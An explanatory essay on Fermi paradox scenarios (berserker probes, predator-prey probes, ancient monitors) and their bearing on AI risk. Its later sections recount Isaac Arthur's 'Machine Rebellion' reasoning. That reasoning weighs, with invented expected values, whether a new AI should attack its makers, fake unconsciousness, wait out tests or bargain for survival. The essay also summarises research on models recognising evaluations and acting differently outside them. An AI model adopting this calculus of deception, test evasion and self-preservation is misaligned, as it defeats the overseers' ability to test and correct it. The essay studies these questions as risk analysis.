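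If berserkers respond to radio, humanity began sending signals that could provoke them long ago. A berserker in the Solar System would have noticed strong broadcasts within hours. One *d* light-years away would receive them after *d* years and need another 10*d* years to get here at a tenth of light speed. Brin's example of a signal we can't call back is *I Love Lucy*, which first aired in 1951. Seventy-five years later, humanity's survival rules out only berserkers within about 7 light-years, a region with just a few stars. This is weak evidence against berserkers, although self-replicating machines could easily have placed a guard at every star, and makers who feared rivals would have had good reason to order it.

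A waiting berserker would be as hard to detect as Ivliev's quiet probes, so our failure to see one is not a serious problem by itself. But Ellery expects replication to leave signs of mining and large amounts of clay waste, and there is no evidence of either in the Solar System. The makers' absence is even harder to explain. A civilization that could send weapons to every star could also have settled widely, and its own berserkers would presumably have spared it. The theory works better if the makers have died out or been destroyed by their own machines.

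The machines must then keep to their task for billions of years without supervision. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (Kowald, 2016) argues that with finite resources and lifespans, even the best design always leads to a runaway build-up of copying errors, so every civilization would have only a small sphere of probes around it. This explanation would pass the non-exclusivity test, because it would apply to all builders. It would also make berserkers unnecessary as an explanation, since no probes would get far. Life on Earth is a partial counterexample, since it has copied itself for billions of years without breaking down because natural selection removes most harmful errors.

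Natural selection, however, would favor berserkers that abandoned their original orders. A berserker that stopped carrying bombs and guarding quiet planets could put those resources into making more copies. Over time, its descendants would outnumber the berserkers that still hunted, and the galaxy would fill with ordinary replicators that have no reason to hide. Very accurate copying would prevent this, but it would also remove one way harmless probes might become berserkers. The theory is therefore more plausible if someone designed the machines as weapons from the start.

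The non-exclusivity test also applies to defence. If 10,000 civilizations arose and berserkers destroyed 99.9 percent of them, about ten would survive. To break the silence, a survivor would only have to hold its own region and remain visible there, not defeat the whole fleet. Berserkers can try again after a failure, and a young civilization on a single planet is vulnerable to something as simple as a redirected asteroid. But the berserkers would still need an almost perfect record against many kinds of opponents, some of whom might detect them early.

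A commenter on Centauri Dreams proposed that some survivors would build machines to hunt the berserkers and whoever made them. If these hunters destroyed every replicator before it spread, the galaxy could also end up quiet. But the hunters would have to copy themselves accurately too, and they would be hard to distinguish from berserkers.

### When probes prey on one another

Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested in 2005 that we might not see probes because they prey on one another. A finished probe is a convenient supply of refined material, so a copying error that made one probe treat others as raw material could create a population of predators. The Nadj family of California had argued similarly in a letter to Physics Today in the early 1980s that the system that stops probes from cannibalizing their siblings would eventually break down.

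Forgan tested the idea with the Lotka-Volterra equations, which biologists use for animals such as foxes and rabbits. The simulation placed 500 stars in the part of the galaxy thought most suitable for life and linked them in a network, so that both kinds of probe could travel between neighbours. For the prey *R* and the predators *P* at one star, leaving out travel, the equations are

d*R*/d*t* = *bR*(1 − *R*/*K*) − *aRP*

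d*P*/d*t* = *eRP* − *mP*

Here *b* is the prey's growth rate, *K* is the largest number of prey the system can support, and *a* is the rate at which predators consume them. The predators multiply at a rate *e* for each unit of prey and die at a rate *m*. Forgan started with a mixed population at one star and let it spread.

In the basic run, the predator and prey populations rose and fell in cycles of about 9 million years, and the swings shrank until both settled. With Forgan's values, the equations settle at about 1,000 prey and 430 predators per star, in systems that could support 20,000 prey. The predators remove 95 percent of the prey, but hundreds of thousands of probes remain across the network. Forgan also varied the prey's growth rate, the capacity of each system and the flow of probes between stars. Some runs kept oscillating, but large numbers of probes survived, and Forgan judged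 the proposal "in effect not a solution at all".

The exact numbers mean little, because nobody knows the rates. In these equations, the prey settle at *m*/*e*, which Forgan kept at 1, meaning a thousand probes. Predators that multiplied a thousand times more readily would leave an average of one prey probe per star. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, found a more basic problem. The equations assume that predators starve without prey, as foxes do without rabbits, but a predatory probe can still mine asteroids. When they added this to the model, the predators drove the original probes to extinction and then multiplied just as fast, so more efficient predators would fill the galaxy with predators rather than empty it.

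Wiley adds the geometrical objection that predators cannot catch probes at the edge of an expanding region, because those probes move outwards at full speed, while the predators appear behind them and must also stop to reproduce. Predators may leave some regions beyond the point where they arose unvisited, but probes from other civilizations could fill those gaps.

In a 2021 comment reproduced in Fourmilab's *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (2021), Hanson cited Forgan's result as evidence that berserkers do not explain the silence. Forgan's model is too limited to support that conclusion because it contains no civilizations. Its predators eat other probes, whereas Brin's berserkers attack civilizations that use radio. The result does count against any version of the theory in which berserkers keep the galaxy free of machines, since the berserkers would themselves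 be numerous machines.

### Abandoned machines and silent monitors

In *The Fermi Paradox & Zombie AI*, Arthur (2025) asked whether ancient AI remnants might be watching civilizations and perhaps influencing them. Machines that merely outlast their makers, like machine civilizations, make the silence harder to explain. Zombie AI could explain the silence only if it suppressed new civilizations, and that explanation faces the same objections as the berserker theory.

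The two ideas overlap so much that Arthur covered them in a single 80-second chapter of *5 Fermi Paradox Explanations I Love, 7 That Fall Flat*. His verdict is not clear from the chapter's title or from the descriptions of the other episodes on these machines.

An abandoned machine will eventually wear out unless it can replace its parts. If it can replace all of them, it is close to being a self-replicating machine, and small errors can build up in its instructions. Zombie AI that is still working after a billion years would therefore need either to copy its instructions with extraordinary accuracy or to have a purpose that can survive a good deal of change, such as simple persistence. An order to guard one particular species might not survive that much change.

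Monitors need less equipment. *Ancient Machine Monitors*, an episode of Science & Futurism with Isaac Arthur, covers machines from the alien device on the Moon in Arthur C. Clarke's story "The Sentinel" to defence systems in deep space. A device that only watches could sit unnoticed near Earth for millions of years. Freitas argued in *Extraterrestrial Intelligence in the Solar System* that knowledge may be the only cargo worth sending between stars, so visitors would have little reason to mine or settle. That could explain why the Solar System looks untouched. It would not explain why the rest of the galaxy does too, unless the monitors also kept every civilization from expanding, which would require the same near-perfect record as the berserkers.

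Astronomers can at least look for monitors. In the early 1980s, Freitas searched the points near Earth and the Moon where an object can hold its position using little fuel, and found nothing. AI models have since found debris from human missions in orbital photographs of the Moon, and the same method could reveal an alien probe on the surface if dust has not buried it.

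## How the Fermi scenarios shape the outlook on AI risk

The objections to Garrett's argument may show that AI is a poor Great Filter, but they are not evidence that AI is safe. An AI that killed its makers and then spread across the galaxy would be visible, so it cannot explain the Great Silence, even though it wiped out the species that built it. *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* gives an extreme example. Suppose a planet has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of producing an intelligent species, and each such species has a 1 in 10 chance of surviving the arrival of superintelligent AI. We would see no other civilizations because intelligent species are so rare, yet AI would destroy nine in ten of the species that built it.

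### Is the silence reassuring?

Some people have nevertheless taken the silence as good news about AI. *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*, a post on LessWrong, assumes that Earth is unlikely to be unique. It argues that something must then stop civilizations from growing without limit, and that this cannot be machines that consume everything in reach. It concludes that there is no good reason to worry about such machines, but plenty of reason to worry about whatever the real filter is. A commenter objected that astronomers see no surviving civilizations either. Perhaps nobody else within sight ever reached humanity's stage, in which case the silence does not show what happens to those who do.

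A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much reassurance an empty sky offers. Suppose it is equally likely that 10,000 earlier civilizations reached humanity's stage or that none did. Suppose it is also equally likely that a civilization at this stage has a 1 in 2 chance of building an AI that kills it and expands, or a 1 in a million chance. This gives four combinations, each with a probability of 25 percent. An empty sky practically rules out the combination of many civilizations and frequent takeovers, and fits the other three about equally well. The probability that takeovers are frequent drops from 50 percent to about 33 percent, and humanity's own risk drops from 25 percent to about 17 percent, which is still high.

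If 10,000 civilizations got as far as ours and AI takeovers are rare, something else must have kept nearly all of them from expanding peacefully. A commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* concluded that a late filter other than AI would mean an unidentified danger much more likely than an AI takeover.

The result also depends on how one counts observers. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, people should favor hypotheses on which more observers share their situation. In the example, this gives the worlds with many civilizations about 10,000 times more weight, and the probability that takeovers are frequent falls to about 1 in 10,000. Grace reaches a similar conclusion in *SIA says AI is no big threat*. However, the same assumption makes a large late filter more likely, which increases concern about other dangers.

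Grace contrasts this with the Self-Sampling Assumption, under which people reason as if they were a random member of some group of observers. If the group includes AIs, a takeover that fills the universe with them would make it very surprising to be one of the few humans who lived before it, so people should not expect a takeover. If the group excludes AIs, a takeover would end the group soon and make being alive now unsurprising, so people should strongly expect a takeover. There is no agreed way to decide which minds belong in the group.

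The silence is even weaker evidence if the machines spread at nearly the speed of light. The only observers left would be on planets the machines had not reached, and their sky would look empty. All four combinations in the example would then fit the silence, and the probability that takeovers are frequent would stay at 50 percent. Humanity's apparently late arrival is evidence against this scenario, but one commenter on the UFAI post asked whether humans are late.

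The same commenter noted that even if every civilization handled AI successfully and then expanded at this speed, a young species would see the same sky. We therefore cannot infer from the silence how often civilizations lose control of their machines. Estimates based on the same invented numbers range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2, so research on AI itself is a much better guide to the danger.

### The argument of "Machine Rebellion"

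The Fermi Paradox could also affect AI risk through the AI's own reasoning. Isaac Arthur's *Machine Rebellion* (2017) examined which fears of AI turning on humanity are valid. Its main example is Skynet, the defence computer in the *Terminator* films, which starts a nuclear war when its operators try to switch it off. Arthur points out that a manual switch should work in about a second, or a minute if two people have to turn keys, while missiles take far longer to arrive. The plot works only if a whole group of experts missed every obvious safeguard.

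A superintelligent machine ought to notice this as well. In *Machine Rebellion*, Arthur imagines one that has just become conscious, can read about humanity and wants above all to survive. The argument against attacking has four steps:

1. The machine cannot know that it sees the whole board. If its makers' security looks absurdly weak, they may want it to believe that, and a better layer may lie behind.
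2. It may be inside a simulation. Its makers built all its senses and know how to fake their inputs. They also have an obvious motive to test a new AI before trusting it, so easy access to a nuclear arsenal looks suspiciously convenient.
3. Others may be watching. The silence might mean that the machine has the universe to itself, or that older civilizations exist and have chosen to leave Earth alone. They could take genocide as a sign that the machine is a threat to them too.
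4. It has alternatives. It can pretend not to be conscious while it learns more, go into exile or negotiate. Arthur suggests that it could offer the encrypted design of a fusion reactor, set to delete itself unless the machine keeps sending a code.

Arthur illustrates the third step with a losing chess player who could hit the opponent with the clock. One reason players don't do this is that people outside the game would intervene. An immortal machine would also find it hard to excuse a genocide later, because it would have committed the crime itself, whereas a species can blame its ancestors.

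The argument can be put as an expected-value calculation, again with invented numbers. The machine values sole control of Earth at 100, secure coexistence at 90 and its own destruction at 0. If everything is as it seems, an attack succeeds 95 percent of the time. Bargaining succeeds 90 percent of the time, so it is worth 0.9 × 90 = 81. Let *h* be the probability that some hidden fact, such as a test, a second layer of security or a watching civilization, makes any attack fatal. An attack is then worth

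0.95 × (1 − *h*) × 100.

When the machine has no doubt (*h* is zero), attacking is worth 95, more than bargaining. When *h* is 20 percent, attacking is worth only 76, less than bargaining. The two are equal when *h* is about 15 percent. Arthur adds that the machine knows its makers talk about fates worse than death. If a failed attack is worth −100 and failed bargaining is still worth 0, bargaining becomes the better choice at a doubt of only about 5 percent.

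A modest doubt can therefore deter a machine that is nearly certain to win. But this is true only if coexistence is almost as good for the machine as victory, and if hidden facts threaten only a machine that attacks. *Machine Rebellion* gives reasons for both conditions, though neither holds for every machine.

### Objections and replies

A machine might wait until it is sure. Arthur considers this option and replies that waiting is risky because the makers become more likely to see through the pretence. The machine also has to consider that the test may continue until it voluntarily gives up the power to kill everyone. In the example, suppose waiting reduces *h* to 5 percent but carries a 5 percent risk of discovery and destruction. Waiting and then attacking is worth 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 100, or about 86, which is more than bargaining is worth. Arthur's reply works only if the machine can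 never settle its doubts, or if the makers are good at catching it.

*Machine Rebellion* raises the related objection that living humans will always pose some threat, so the machine should kill them as soon as that is the safer course. Arthur answers that the machine cannot compare the risks precisely because it does not know who else might react to a genocide. But uncertainty also makes coexistence riskier. Humans who built one superintelligence could build another, and the machine has no guarantee that the new one would tolerate it.

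Some machines may value their goal above survival. The usual example is the paperclip maximizer, an AI that a factory builds to make paperclips and learn better ways of making them. It eventually turns the whole galaxy, including people, into paperclips and the machines that make them. It does this to people because their atoms are useful, not because it hates them. Suppose sharing the world with humans would give it only 1 percent of the paperclips it could make alone. Bargaining is then worth 0.9, and it is the better choice only if *h* exceeds 99 percent.

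Arthur notes that the maximizer would still try to survive so that it could make more paperclips, and that it might spare humans who agreed to help. Space might allow a better bargain, because Earth is such a tiny part of the galaxy that a maximizer could leave it alone and lose almost nothing. But turning the rest of the galaxy into paperclips is the behavior that older civilizations would be most likely to notice, so sparing Earth would not remove the threat they pose.

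The machine may also take the silence as proof that no one will punish it. Arthur replies that it cannot rule out older civilizations able to crush it, and that their restraint so far doesn't show how they would respond to a new threat. He is right that the machine can't be certain, but to act, it only needs to believe the risk is low. Arthur remarks that humans have committed genocide several times. No outsider intervened, so a machine could reasonably conclude that no one is watching or that any watchers don't care.

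The deterrent also requires watchers who would punish an AI for exterminating its makers but tolerate one that coexisted with them. Berserkers might attack any technological civilization, in which case sparing its makers would not protect an AI. Some watchers might even prefer a planet run by one predictable machine. The silence does not indicate what any watchers want.

*Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the idea by proposing that humanity broadcast a warning that Earth may soon produce a hostile superintelligence. In the discussion, a defender compared this to shouting out of an open window that a man named Jack is about to kill you, when neither you nor Jack knows whether any police are outside. A critic replied that the broadcast would make no difference. Help from 1,000 light-years away would come too late for humans,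 since the message and the response would take at least 2,000 years. The delay would matter less to an immortal machine, but the machine would have those 2,000 years to prepare.

*Game theory effect of potential alien civilizations on AI* gives a different reason for restraint: a superintelligence might want human allies against alien rivals because biological minds are less predictable. It is hard to see why a machine that can design other minds would need humans for this.

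This applies only to a machine that thinks about its situation. Arthur chose the title *Machine Rebellion* rather than "AI rebellion" to include systems that do not. A supervisory program with no awareness could expel or kill large numbers of people if someone changed its definition of a citizen. The possibility of being watched could not deter such a program, though it might deter the person who made the change.

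### Three ways to make an AI

How an AI would weigh these risks depends on its goals, which depend on how people make it. *Machine Rebellion* distinguishes three methods: letting the machine learn everything for itself, programming it completely, and copying a human mind. Arthur expects most real systems to mix them, as colors on a screen mix red, green and blue.

Arthur considers pure self-learning the most dangerous way to create an AI. Evolution gives living things fairly predictable basic motives, such as survival and reproduction, even when their behavior looks strange. A machine that learns with little programming may end up with a motive unrelated to any of these, as the paperclip maximizer does. Such a machine could be less like us than aliens are, since they presumably evolved. A copied human mind would start with familiar motives, though these include cruelty and ambition.

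Today's language models do not fit neatly into one category. Developers set up a training process that adjusts billions of numbers and then study the resulting behavior, rather than writing that behavior line by line. The podcast Clearer Thinking (2025) asked whether anyone can predict the behavior of entities that are "grown" rather than "crafted". Arthur had earlier raised the same worry about self-learning. But the models learn first from an enormous amount of human writing, so they also resemble a rough copy of many human minds.

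Arthur partly foresaw this when he predicted in the episode that a self-learning machine would take the "lazy path" of studying existing human knowledge, including philosophy, ethics and poetry as well as mathematics. Learning from human writing makes today's models less alien than a machine that learned alone, and lets them discuss human values fluently. That fluency does not show that they hold those values, because a model can learn to predict what a kind person would write without becoming kind. Human writing also includes many descriptions of AI tests and rebellions, which a model could use to infer that it might be in a test.

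### Can models recognize a test?

Arthur's second step, that a machine may be unable to tell a test from reality, is no longer purely hypothetical. Researchers call a model's ability to recognize a test "evaluation awareness". *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 12 language models. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Each model read the transcripts and answered up to five questions about each, such as whether the conversation served a practical task or measured the model's performance. The researchers chose each model's questions from a list of 20, based on which worked best for that model. A transcript's score was the share of answers that called it an evaluation.

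The researchers used AUROC to measure how well the scores separated the two kinds of transcript. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation scores higher than a randomly chosen piece of real use, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. In each of the three commercial families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model scored highest.

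Models can therefore often recognize present-day tests, which weakens Arthur's deterrent, because a machine that reliably spots tests can behave well during them and act differently afterwards. But the models also often mistook real use for a test, which helps Arthur's case. In a separate experiment, six models judged real conversations that they and the others had produced, answering two questions about each. On average, 41 percent of answers called a conversation an evaluation when Claude had produced it, compared with 53 percent for GPT and 60 percent for Gemini.

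Those percentages may be too high, because a question that mentions evaluation can make a model suspicious. AUROC is less sensitive to this, since it depends only on the order of the scores. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on how well models would recognize tests without prompting, provided the models answer honestly. The study does not measure whether models wonder about tests unprompted or act on their suspicions. It also uses ordinary transcripts, which are very different from the perfectly simulated world that Arthur's machine would have to see through.

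The deterrent also works only if a machine behaves better when it suspects a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that this depends on what the model is told. Describing a situation as hypothetical made one mid-sized model comply with harmful requests 30 percentage points more often. Telling models that the situation was real, or that someone would grade the response, reduced average compliance by about 5 to 6 points. Arthur's machine imagines a judge who will switch it off if it fails, but a machine that imagined a game without consequences might attack more readily.

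### From deterrence to alignment

In *Machine Rebellion*, coexistence is mainly an option that a cautious machine might prefer to war. Arthur has returned to the relationship between humans and AI in later episodes. One of them, *Coexistence of Humans & AI*, is centrally about whether humanity can survive its own creations and learn to live with them.

In *Aliens vs AI*, Arthur (2024) asked whether aliens or AI would be worse for humanity and which would win a battle between them. The 2017 argument used possible aliens as a check on AI, but a civilization strong enough to stop a hostile superintelligence would also be strong enough to destroy humanity. Any aliens who reached Earth could well be machines, so the two sides may not be distinct.

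Arthur's approach changes most clearly in *AI Alignment* (2025), where he asks whether people can build AI that truly serves humanity. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. The longest chapter, at almost six minutes, covers approaches to alignment. Others cover degrees of control over AI and the global and political side of the problem. None of the chapter titles mentions aliens or the Fermi Paradox.

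*Machine Rebellion* already gave examples of what can go wrong. In a story by Isaac Asimov, robots ordered to protect and obey humans decide that they count as human themselves. In the television series *Babylon 5*, a species builds a weapon to kill aliens but defines "alien" so badly that the weapon exterminates its creators. Fear of a hidden observer would not have helped in either case, because the machines believed they were following their orders.
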